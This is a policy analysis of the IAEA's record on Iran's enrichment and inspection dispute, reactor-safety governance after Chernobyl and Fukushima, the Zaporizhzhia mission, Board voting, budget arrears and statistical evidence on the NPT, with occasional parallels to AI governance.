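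Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% usual for weapons. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 60% it has 1.7, and at 90% it has 1.1, so nearly all the unwanted atoms are already gone at 60%. The effort of enrichment is measured in separative work units. Producing 90% material containing 25 kg of uranium-235 takes more than 5,000 units if a plant starts from natural uranium, but only about 60 if it starts from uranium at 60% and leaves waste at 20%. If an advanced Iranian centrifuge does five units a year, which is a reasonable guess, 170 of them could do that last step in less than a month. Iran would then still have to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal and build a working weapon.

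A workshop of that size would be easy to hide, which is why the agency worries so much about the enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Iran has told the agency that the plant was attacked. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the war, those tunnels held uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance.

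The agency told Iran at the end of July 2025 that a check of the stock was overdue, citing its one-month detection goal. By November 2026 inspectors had not checked the uranium for about 17 months. The agency has said it believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% is still at one site, but no inspector has measured it.

Even if inspectors returned, they could not quickly account for Iran's uranium. They would have to find the containers, some perhaps under rubble, and compare their contents with the June 2025 estimate. A shortfall could mean that Iran had moved uranium to a secret plant, or that a bomb had buried or scattered it. Accounting for 69 kg of plutonium at Japan's Tokai plant took years, even though the government cooperated and the building was intact. The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by years, but they gave it a plausible explanation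 for any uranium it decides to hide.

### Whether a state can suspend inspections

The UK, France, Germany and the United States argue that safeguards continue in wartime. In a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), they say that no state can suspend its agreement "under any circumstances". They add that no technical or nuclear-safety problem now keeps inspectors out, and that the Statute required the Board to refer Iran. They had put off the referral for over a year to give Iran time.

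Najafi answers that the attacks have made it impossible for Iran to carry out its treaty obligations. He relies on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases allow a party to suspend a treaty when unforeseen events prevent it from performing or radically change the circumstances. He also points out that the agency stopped inspecting first, because it thought Iran was too dangerous for its staff. He argues that no country can offer inspectors safe access under threat of more bombing.

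This argument works well for the weeks of bombing, and perhaps for collapsed tunnels, but less well for what Iran has refused since. The agency has asked for a written report on the damaged plants and their uranium, and has offered to study the design of the new enrichment plant at an office in Tehran. Neither requires entering a bombed building. Inspectors went to Bushehr in June 2026, five weeks after the last reported attack there, but Iran later refused them access to a research reactor and laboratories in Tehran that the 2025 strikes had missed. Iran seems to be bargaining rather than unable to cooperate, since Grossi told the Board in September that it would not do so "until there is some agreement in the wider political negotiation", as quoted in Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*.

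Najafi's legal position is also hard to follow. He told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, but his government had signed a law suspending cooperation. His other main point was that the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material. This is irrelevant because the Board may act when the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion, and the 2025 finding was about undeclared work. He also noted that the Board closed its file on Iran's past in December 2015. Grossi replied in October that the recent resolutions deal with questions the agency has raised since 2020.

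Before the September vote, Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the agency "lacks a legal basis" even to report on Iran, according to Mint. They consider the old Security Council resolutions no longer in force, so in their view the agency has no authority to check whether Iran obeys them. But Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, is a separate obligation that does not depend on whether snapback was lawful.

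The Western case has a different weakness, which is that the United States, one of the states making it, has attacked Iran. It was negotiating with Iran two days before it attacked in February. On 4 September Trump said that American forces "may hit Pickaxe very soon", referring to a fortified mountain site near Natanz, and five days later his government's resolution demanding access passed. The Board condemned Israel within days of its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but it did not condemn the strikes of June 2025. Grossi repeated at the time that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. In September 2025 Iran and several allies drafted a General Conference resolution against such attacks, but withdrew it after heavy American lobbying.

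### Inspection and targeting

Iran also says that what inspectors learn could guide the next strikes. The first war began a day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the second began a day after an agency report described activity at bombed sites. Iranian officials have accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel. The agency denies this.

The timing proves little, because Israel had planned its June attack for months. The agency based its February 2026 observations on commercial satellite images, and the American and Israeli militaries could get better images of their own. The agency's list of sites hit in the following weeks does not include the Isfahan tunnels, where it had reported the traffic.

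The more general worry is reasonable, though, even if nothing leaks. An inspection would establish which tunnels are still usable, how much uranium survived and where it is, none of which satellites can see. The Director General would then report the findings to a Board that includes the United States. There is also a precedent in Iraq, where US intelligence used the UN commission looking for banned non-nuclear weapons to eavesdrop on the country's leaders, according to American newspaper reports in 1999. An international register of the largest AI data centres, with their locations and power supplies, would be open to the same objection.

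The agency could partly address this by keeping exact locations out of its reports, or by letting a small team hold them in Vienna. The 1971 rules already let inspectors study sensitive designs on the government's premises. But the Board would find it hard to judge a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, and keeping locations secret would not stop anyone from bombing a site they had found by other means. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, says Iran built underground because of American and Israeli threats. Building underground has made its plants harder to monitor as well as harder to destroy.

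In October Grossi suggested going back to the Cairo agreement and offered to take Iran's legitimate security concerns into account. Iran wrote to him on 3 November that Trump's threats still ruled out normal inspections. At the Board's meeting Najafi said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). On 29 November Eslami said that the agency could not demand access while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi could ask the Board to condemn the strikes, but he cannot give Iran the assurance it wants most, that the United States and Israel will not attack again.

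## Chernobyl, Fukushima and the agency's advisory role in reactor safety

The IAEA has no legal right to inspect the safety of a nuclear power station, unlike the right to inspect that it has in Iran. Governments license their own reactors and decide when to close them. The agency writes safety standards and sends teams to review a plant if a government invites them. Accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 persuaded governments to give it more of this work, but not the power to license or close a reactor.

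### Why safety stayed national

The agency's founders expected it to have a larger role in reactor safety because they thought most countries would get reactors and fuel through it and would have to follow its safety rules in return. Fischer notes that its planners even suggested in 1957 that inspectors check safety and safeguards on the same visit. But most countries bought directly from suppliers, so the rules applied to few plants. The Board separated the two kinds of inspection in 1961, and in 1976 it replaced safety inspections with advice.

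The agency's safety standards generally bind only its own operations and the projects it assists. In 1972 the agency began assessing the safety of research reactors, mainly because supply agreements required it, and by mid-1995 it had made 123 assessments in 37 countries. A government can also make the standards binding by writing them into national law. The rules on transporting radioactive material apply most widely, because the international codes for shipping and air cargo incorporate them.

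The Board decided in 1974 that the agency's new safety standards for power reactors would only be recommendations, and it rejected binding rules again in the 1980s. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain often stressed that national authorities bore the ultimate responsibility for safety. Their argument has some merit, since a regulator that could point to an international licence would have an excuse when something went wrong. The experts who began drafting a safety convention in 1992 had a more practical concern, that technical standards written into a treaty would be hard to update.

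Commercial secrecy was a weaker reason. The agency had long wanted a worldwide system for reporting reactor incidents but met resistance, apparently because reports might show that a particular design was prone to accidents. AI developers could raise the same objection to an incident register. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, whose members were mostly Western countries, began a trial system in 1980, and the IAEA opened it to its own members in 1983. By April 1997 the system held 2,522 reports.

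Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs), which the agency introduced in 1982, carry out its best-known reviews. Five or six experts from various countries and two or three of the agency's staff spend about three weeks studying how managers and operators run a plant. They don't assess its overall safety or compare it with other plants. If a safety review finds glaring faults, the agency can only write to the government and urge it to fix them. By the end of 1995, these teams had reviewed 69 plants in 28 countries. Among members with working power reactors, only Belgium, India and Kazakhstan had not received a team.

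### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but a less experienced country would clearly have needed outside help. Eklund, then Director General, proposed one treaty requiring governments to report accidents promptly and another arranging assistance, but the Board thought guidelines would be enough.

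The guidelines did not prevent a reactor from exploding at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Operators had switched off safety systems for a test, and when they tried to stop the reactor, a flaw in its control rods probably worsened a surge in power. Engineers had discovered that flaw at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but the Soviet authorities had done little about it. The authorities said nothing publicly about the accident for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

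The Chernobyl accident forced about 116,000 people to leave their homes in 1986. Radiation killed 28 workers and firefighters within three months. An international conference in 1996 estimated that the accident would eventually cause about 6,600 fatal cancers among residents of the contaminated areas, but warned that such estimates are uncertain.

Blix, by then Director General, went to Moscow in early May 1986. Experts drafted conventions on early notification and on assistance in July and August, and the General Conference adopted both in September, five months after the Chernobyl accident. Fischer calls this a speed record. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. Brazil made the first request for help in 1987, after scavengers in the city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source.

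The drafters could work quickly because they had the earlier guidelines to build on and were asking governments for very little. Under the notification convention, a government must report an accident if the release could cross a border and affect another country's radiological safety. It doesn't have to let anyone into its reactors or change how it runs them. A breach is also fairly easy to detect, since neighbouring countries can measure fallout themselves, as Sweden did.

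Getting dangerous reactors closed was much harder. In 1990 the agency sent teams to examine reactors of an early Soviet design in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Soon after reunification, Germany decided to dismantle its plants of this type. Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania later agreed to close their oldest Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining the European Union. Lithuania gave up two reactors of the Chernobyl type, even though nuclear power had supplied 83% of its electricity in the mid-1990s. The IAEA's assessments gave governments a technical basis for such decisions, but the EU could offer membership in return for closures.

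### A treaty enforced by discussion

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in 1994, regulates domestic matters more closely than the 1986 treaties do. Each party must license and inspect its civilian power reactors, keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and review the safety of every existing plant. If a party can't bring a plant up to standard, it must close the plant as soon as practically possible. But the convention doesn't include the agency's detailed standards, so each government decides for itself whether its plants are safe enough.

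The only pressure to comply comes from peer review. At least every three years, each government submits a report, answers written questions from the others and defends its record at a meeting in Vienna. The discussions are confidential, and a poor performance carries no penalty. *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, prepared by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the April 2026 meeting, goes through the convention article by article, covers points from earlier peer review, and includes a section by the American industry's own safety body. A regulator that has to explain itself to well-informed colleagues may well improve, but if its government sees no need for change, the other parties can only ask again at the next meeting.

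### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the plant's emergency generators. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

Japan had been through four rounds of peer review under the convention by then. Its nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the same conflict of aims that had worried the IAEA's founders. An IAEA team that reviewed the regulator in 2007 recommended that Japan clarify how the regulator shared its work with a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission. But the team accepted that the regulator was independent in practice, and only suggested that the law could make this clearer. Japan did not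 move the regulator out of the ministry until 2012.

The advice to Japan was mild on the most important point, so it would be too simple to say that Japan ignored good advice. The team was also there to review the regulator, not the height of the sea wall. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but it gave the regulator that figure only four days before the accident. Foreign experts who rely on what their hosts show them would probably not have found it. The agency did offer reviews of natural hazards, and Fischer records that about two-thirds of its 99 engineering reviews up to mid-1995 looked at earthquake risks in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Several governments there strengthened their plants afterwards, but these countries already knew they had a problem and had asked for help.

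Yukiya Amano, the Director General in 2011, wanted safety reviews to depend less on invitations from governments. In June he suggested that agency teams review one in ten nuclear plants, chosen at random, over three years, so that every operator would have to be ready. Several governments resisted. The action plan that the General Conference endorsed in September encouraged countries to host reviews but left the choice to them. Germany and others found the plan too weak.

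In December 2013, Switzerland proposed amending the convention itself to require countries to design new plants to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination beyond the site. Countries would also have had to apply this objective to existing plants, which could have required expensive changes to old reactors. The United States opposed the amendment, arguing that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules in the meantime. Delay was a real risk, since the IAEA's own 1999 amendment to enlarge its Board had still not taken effect.

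In February 2015 the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It keeps the Swiss objective for new plants but calls only for reasonably practicable improvements at existing ones, and it isn't legally binding. Governments do report on its principles, as the United States did in its 2026 report. The European Union, which has the power to pass laws on reactor safety, had already made a similar objective binding on its members in 2014.

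### How the operators police each other

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. They had a financial reason to care about each other's plants, because under US law, if one reactor has a serious accident, the owners of all the others must help pay the compensation. The most they can owe is now more than $150 million per reactor. They also feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared danger.

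INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The team gives the plant a numerical grade, and the company's chief executive hears the findings directly. INPO also accredits training and shares lessons from incidents.

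The grades are confidential but have consequences. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session in which chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. An executive quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said that if the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways the institute holds companies to account. Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power and a harsh critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. The NRC requires plants to carry insurance, so membership, though formally voluntary, is close to mandatory in practice.

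American plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since 2000, partly because they have fewer unplanned shutdowns. Rees attributes much of the early improvement in safety to self-regulation. But INPO covers every American plant, so there are no plants without it to compare, and much else changed over the same period. The industry's lobby group, NEI, names INPO as one of several causes, along with the companies and the regulator, in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Jeff Place, who works for INPO, gives the power companies' staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the sale of plants to larger,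 more competitive companies was associated with a 10% rise in operating performance. Their study measured output rather than safety, but so do many of the figures cited in INPO's favour.

Individual cases suggest that peer pressure needs a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change. Its criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. Both INPO and the NRC failed to notice in time that acid was eating through the steel of a reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left to hold in the pressure.

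Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid with INPO's teams, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a bad grade leads to repairs. INPO's board consists of executives from the companies it inspects. According to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, can advise the board but doesn't control it.

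Operators elsewhere copied the idea after Chernobyl. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989, during the Cold War, and engineers from both sides began to visit each other's plants. Governments might have taken much longer to agree to this. But WANO's members work under many different regulators and insurers, so it can't count on either to punish a poor review. TEPCO was a member, but WANO's reviews before 2011 dealt mainly with how staff ran a plant and didn't test the assumptions behind its design, such as the height of a possible tsunami. After Fukushima, WANO added emergency planning and some design questions to its reviews and made them more frequent.

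The commission that investigated Deepwater Horizon considered whether oil companies could have their own INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, it noted that both industries need government permission to operate and that in both, every company's reputation depends on the worst performer. But when the owners of American reactors founded INPO, there were only 26 of them, and they mostly did not compete for customers. Oil companies compete, as AI companies do, and have more reason to keep technical details from each other.

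### The experts at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. The agency's Board called on Russia to withdraw, but it hasn't. The agency has kept a team at the plant since September 2022, according to IAEA's *Update 258* (2024), and it later posted teams at Ukraine's other nuclear plants. The thirty-seventh Zaporizhzhia team arrived in November 2026 with four specialists, protected by Russian officers, according to TASS's *Regular rotation of IAEA inspectors takes place at Zaporozhye NPP*.

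All six reactors are in cold shutdown and need much less cooling than working reactors, but cooling them and the spent fuel still requires electricity. The plant had ten outside power lines before the war, and by autumn 2026 it depended on one. When that line fails, diesel generators take over. IAEA's *Update 333* reports that the plant had lost all outside power 12 times by 13 December 2025. The total reached 28 on 25 November 2026, so more than half of the losses happened in the last year of a war that had lasted nearly five. According to Fakti.bg's *IAEA* (2026), Ukraine's nuclear operator gives different figures because it counts separate events differently.

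The team's clearest success is getting power lines repaired. Technicians can't work under fire, so the agency negotiates short local ceasefires with Russia and Ukraine. The fifth began on 27 February 2026, according to the IAEA's *Update 342* (2026), and Grossi arranged the eighth in October. Both governments evidently want to avoid a meltdown enough to stop shooting around a line for a few days. But the repairs don't last. The independent Russian news site The Insider reports that within weeks fighting destroyed the equipment repaired in October, and that the plant's other main line suffered heavy damage again after a repair in June.

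The experts also give the outside world information that comes from neither army. This matters because Russia and Ukraine routinely accuse each other of endangering the plant, as Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) notes. But when their hosts took them to see damaged buildings in the nearby city of Enerhodar, the experts couldn't immediately confirm when or how the damage had happened, according to IAEA's *Update 305*. Russia has also sometimes delayed or refused them access to parts of the site.

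Grossi won't say who is attacking the plant. According to the Iranian news site Javan Online, which cites the Russian agency Interfax, he told reporters in November that his staff are not political analysts and have to be able to verify what they say. That caution probably helps him keep both governments talking, which he needs for the ceasefires. It also means that neither side faces diplomatic consequences for a particular attack as a result of the agency's statements.

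The team's presence hasn't kept the fighting away either. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the fighting had killed or injured several plant workers and contractors, according to TASS's *IAEA chief highlights risks posed by ongoing shelling of Zaporozhye NPP*. The plant has avoided a nuclear accident so far, but it's hard to know how much of that is due to the agency. The shutdown of the reactors and the work of the plant's own staff are at least as important, and the ceasefires have reduced the time the plant spends on generators.

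Diesel was running short by then. The agency had heard of no new deliveries since March, and the plant had set only four of its roughly 20 generators to start automatically. When the last power line failed on 25 November, operators shut down two of those four and stopped heating the site to save fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that the remaining diesel would last more than ten days. Grossi was trying to arrange a ninth ceasefire.

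## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In every case, the agency's access depended on a government's consent or on its defeat in war. Its experts can work at Zaporizhzhia, for example, only because Russia and Ukraine let them. Inspectors learned most in South Africa, which invited them in, and in Iraq, which had lost a war. They learned much less wherever a government refused consent. "The only thing I can do is to have a dialogue with Iran," Grossi said in UNifeed's *IAEA / GROSSI BOARD OF GOVERNORS* (2025), a UN video report. The cases differ more in how each problem came to light and how long governments took to change the rules.

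| Case | What came to light, and through whom | What followed | Rule that changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding, 1946–57 | No violation. Soviet and British bombs ended the American monopoly. | The plan for international ownership failed, and governments accepted a weaker agency. | The Statute | 11 years from Baruch's plan, under 4 from Eisenhower's speech |
| Inspection rules, 1970–71 | No violation. The NPT required inspections. | Industrial countries bargained to protect their firms. | The model comprehensive agreement | 1 year |
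| India, 1974 | A nuclear test, which India carried out openly | The Board took no action, but exporters combined. | The suppliers' guidelines | 3 years 4 months to agree, almost 4 years to publish |
| Iraq, 1991 | A secret enrichment programme, found by inspectors with post-war powers and American data | The Board's first non-compliance finding, and destruction of the equipment | The Additional Protocol | Almost 6 years |
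| South Africa, 1991–93 | Six dismantled bombs, disclosed by the government | Inspectors checked its uranium against 15 years of records. | None specific to the case | 2 years to verify the inventory |
| North Korea, from 1992 | A false plutonium declaration, exposed by the agency's samples | A freeze, withdrawal from the NPT and a bomb | No binding rule on withdrawal, only Resolution 1887 | 16 years from the first notice of withdrawal |
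| Iran, from 2002 | The Natanz plant, revealed by an exiled opposition group | Sanctions, a deal, its collapse and two wars | The 2015 deal, which applied to Iran alone | Almost 13 years |
| Reactor accidents | Fallout from Chernobyl, detected by workers at a Swedish plant | Governments promised to report accidents and to help each other. | The two conventions of 1986 | 5 months |

These times depend on where the count starts. Iraq's delay would be 16 years if the count started with Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, which had already raised doubts about the inspections.

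### Why some rules took longer than others

The size of the shock explains little of the difference. Fukushima was also a major reactor accident, yet governments took almost four years to adopt the Vienna Declaration in response, which is not legally binding.

The demands of each new rule explain more of the difference between the cases. The conventions of 1986 required very little of governments. The Additional Protocol opened many more buildings to inspectors, and the failed Swiss proposal after Fukushima could have made old reactors expensive to keep.

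A small group can take longer to agree than a large one. About fifteen exporters took eight times as long to agree on their guidelines as the whole General Conference took to adopt the Chernobyl conventions. The exporters were competitors, and any condition they accepted could lose them a sale.

Changes also came sooner when governments did not have to sign a new agreement. After Iraq's secret nuclear program was exposed, the Board settled the scope of special inspections within a year but took almost six years to approve the Additional Protocol. Even six years understates the delay, since many states have still not accepted the protocol.

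Rules adopted quickly usually require little, but there are two exceptions. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce export laws, about six months after Western governments had the *BBC China* diverted. The Council can bind governments without their signatures, and its permanent members probably did not see themselves as the resolution's targets. The inspection rules of 1971 also required a great deal of countries like West Germany and Japan, but they carried out a promise already in the NPT, which set a deadline. Even so, neither country's agreement took effect until 1977.

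The rule on leaving the NPT has hardly changed. Any tighter rule would apply to every member, including governments that want to keep the option of leaving. The 2015 deal with Iran went much further than the general rules, but its negotiators could offer Iran relief from sanctions in return, which they could not have offered to every country.

### Who supplies the evidence

The agency made the first discovery itself only in North Korea. Roberts reaches the same conclusion in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* for the violations he reviews. This is a fair count of first alarms, but it omits what inspectors established afterwards. In Iran, exiles revealed Natanz, but the agency uncovered earlier centrifuge work through its own sampling. The count also omits any diversion that a government decided against because it expected inspectors to notice.

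The agency has relied on a few governments, above all the United States, for leads on hidden sites. The United States helped it at Yongbyon and in Baghdad. The agency can reject bad evidence, as it did with the forged Niger documents, but it can't make governments share the evidence they have.

A government with spy satellites therefore strongly influences which countries come under suspicion. It might also say nothing about a secret programme in a friendly country. Commercial satellite images have made the agency less dependent on such governments. But these images show buildings and traffic, while the most damaging evidence against Iraq and Iran was in documents kept indoors.

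### How governments vote on the Board

Whenever the Board has voted on a non-compliance resolution, the accused government has lost. In 1991, Iraq cast the only vote against the finding that it was non-compliant. The Board found North Korea non-compliant in 1993 by 28 votes to 2. It found Syria non-compliant in 2011 by 17 votes to 6, over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own past violations, and their cases caused little argument.

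Governors who don't want to take sides usually abstain. In each of the five votes on Iran set out earlier, held between 2005 and 2026, between 5 and 12 governors abstained and no more than 3 voted against. Because only votes for and against count, a finding passes more easily when governors abstain than when they vote against it. The Syrian resolution passed with votes from fewer than half of the Board's 35 members, since 11 abstained.

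The number of governments that oppose a referral is a poor guide to what the Security Council will do. Three governments voted against referring Iran in 2006, and three did so in 2026. The 2006 opponents were Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, none of which had a veto, while the 2026 opponents included Russia and China, which both have one. China had also voted against referring North Korea in 1993, and Russia and China both voted against referring Syria. The Council imposed no sanctions in response to either of those referrals.

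The votes also leave out violations that never led to a formal finding. In 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Iran's defenders have cited the case as evidence of a double standard ever since.

The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow offers an explanation more favourable to the Board. *Enforcement*, a chapter of his book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), uses data on which nonproliferation agreements each country has joined, and finds that violators belonging to more of them are less likely to face costly punishment. Kaplow argues that membership reveals what a government wants, so others can judge whether punishment would change its behaviour and how much harm the violation would do if it continued. South Korea fits this explanation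 well, because it had just accepted the Additional Protocol and reported the experiments itself. But it is also an American ally, and countries friendly to the United States often join many such agreements, so it is hard to tell whether the Board is rewarding good faith or friendship with the United States.

Selective enforcement could also affect countries that are not accused of anything. Kaplow draws on statistics on weapons programmes among NPT members and on Japan's past debates about the bomb, and finds that governments are more likely to cheat when they see more violations by others. Ignoring one violation may therefore lead other countries to cheat.

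Developing countries have similar suspicions about technical aid. After the Board cancelled or suspended some of Iran's projects, countries including Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained that the Board was using aid as a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the Board couldn't support projects that might lead to proliferation. The same decision can be both political and a precaution against proliferation. Aid also seems to serve as an inducement, since governments at odds with Washington tend to receive more of it while they sit on the Board.

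### A frozen budget and late payers

Safeguards depend on compulsory dues, while technical aid depends on voluntary contributions, as Rentetzi and colleagues note. In May 2026 members owed €124.2 million in regular dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). That was nearly a third of the total for 2025, so the regular budget must be somewhat more than €370 million. About two-fifths of it, or around €150 million a year, goes to verification worldwide. For comparison, the clean-up at Japan's Tokai plant in the 1990s cost $100 million.

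In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann, former officials who worked with or for the agency, describe how its budget became so tight. From the 1960s the main Western contributors consulted privately, as the Geneva Group, on restraining the costs of international organisations. In the 1980s they began to insist on "zero real growth", which lets a budget rise only with prices, and later on "zero nominal growth", which fixes it in cash. If prices rise by 3% a year, a budget fixed in cash buys about 14% less after five years.

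The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) notes that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards keep increasing, which will probably require more money. It says that repeated cash freezes "entail real cuts" and can't continue without affecting the agency's work. The EU still supported the frozen budget for 2027 for the sake of consensus. Freezes are hard to end because even governments that object to them may prefer a frozen budget to no agreed budget.

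Carlson and Tilemann count some 800 inspectors, who carry out almost 3,000 verification activities a year. The figure of 800 is probably closer to the size of the whole safeguards department, including analysts and technicians in Vienna. The agency has been looking for savings in staff benefits, and the EU hopes this won't make it harder to recruit and keep good people.

Donors make up some of the shortfall by paying for the programmes they care about. This funding can be quick and generous, but it lets rich governments restrict the common budget and then choose which extra work gets done. The EU thinks the agency depends too much on such money for its nuclear security work, which helps countries protect material from theft and sabotage.

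Late payment causes more immediate trouble. In 2023, when 44% of members were in arrears, Grossi said he didn't know whether he could "open the shop in one month", as World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reports. He again warned of a serious cash shortage in November 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). By the middle of 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* statement adds that the non-payers included some of the largest contributors. Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as continuing in September, though the agency was still working in November.

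Carlson and Tilemann blame late payments on the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the budget. Their article gives a figure of roughly $250 million, which must be the two countries' share, because the EU's numbers imply a much larger total. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years in arrears, so a large contributor can withhold money for many months without formal penalty. Carlson and Tilemann say the delays "amount to bullying behaviour". The effect may be similar even if that is not the intention. Some of the American delay is habitual, as the United States has paid many international organisations late in the year since the 1980s.

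The agency's staff have proposed raising its cash reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, enough to cover one month of spending, and the EU agrees. The dues outstanding in May would have covered almost four months.

### What the statistics can show

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the NPT and its safeguards. South Africa built its bombs before it joined the treaty, and North Korea tested one after it left. But North Korea may have separated enough plutonium for a bomb while it was a member, so the record is less reassuring than it seems. The record also can't show how many members would have built weapons without the treaty.

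Comparing members with non-members can make the treaty look effective even if it isn't, because governments choose whether to join, and those that don't want a bomb join more readily. Suppose that 20 countries out of 100 want a bomb and that the treaty changes no country's behaviour. If 76 of the 80 countries that don't want a bomb join, along with 8 of the 20 that do, about 10% of members will be seeking one, compared with 75% of non-members.

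CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* separates several kinds of treaty member that look the same in the data. Some governments never wanted a bomb. Others wanted one but joined under pressure from allies or to obtain technology, and were then held back by inspections and the risk of sanctions. A third kind inherited the treaty from earlier leaders and may regret it. The treaty restrains only the last two kinds, but all of these governments have reason to claim they never wanted a bomb.

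Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that had similar estimates. Among the matched cases, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

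Fuhrmann and Lupu's study is much better evidence than a simple comparison. Its result holds up fairly well, since an unmeasured factor would have to be quite strong to reverse it. Of 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, 6 had linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with less proliferation, and the other 7 had found mixed results or no significant link.

Still, the most important unmeasured factor is how much a government wants the bomb, and governments that want it try to hide that. Weapons programmes are also few and secret, so changing the dates of one or two can alter a result. Almost every country had joined the treaty by the late 1990s, so the comparison rests largely on earlier decades. Fuhrmann and Lupu's study makes it likely that the treaty restrained some governments, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

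*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they also faced a security threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying power reactors. These findings bear on the American bet in 1956 that supplying nuclear technology with conditions was safer than withholding it.

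*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010) is a published exchange in which Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's own research focuses on sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment or reprocessing. The distinction matters for policy because if only sensitive assistance is dangerous, exporters could restrict it and still sell reactors, but if all assistance is dangerous, they would have to restrict much more.

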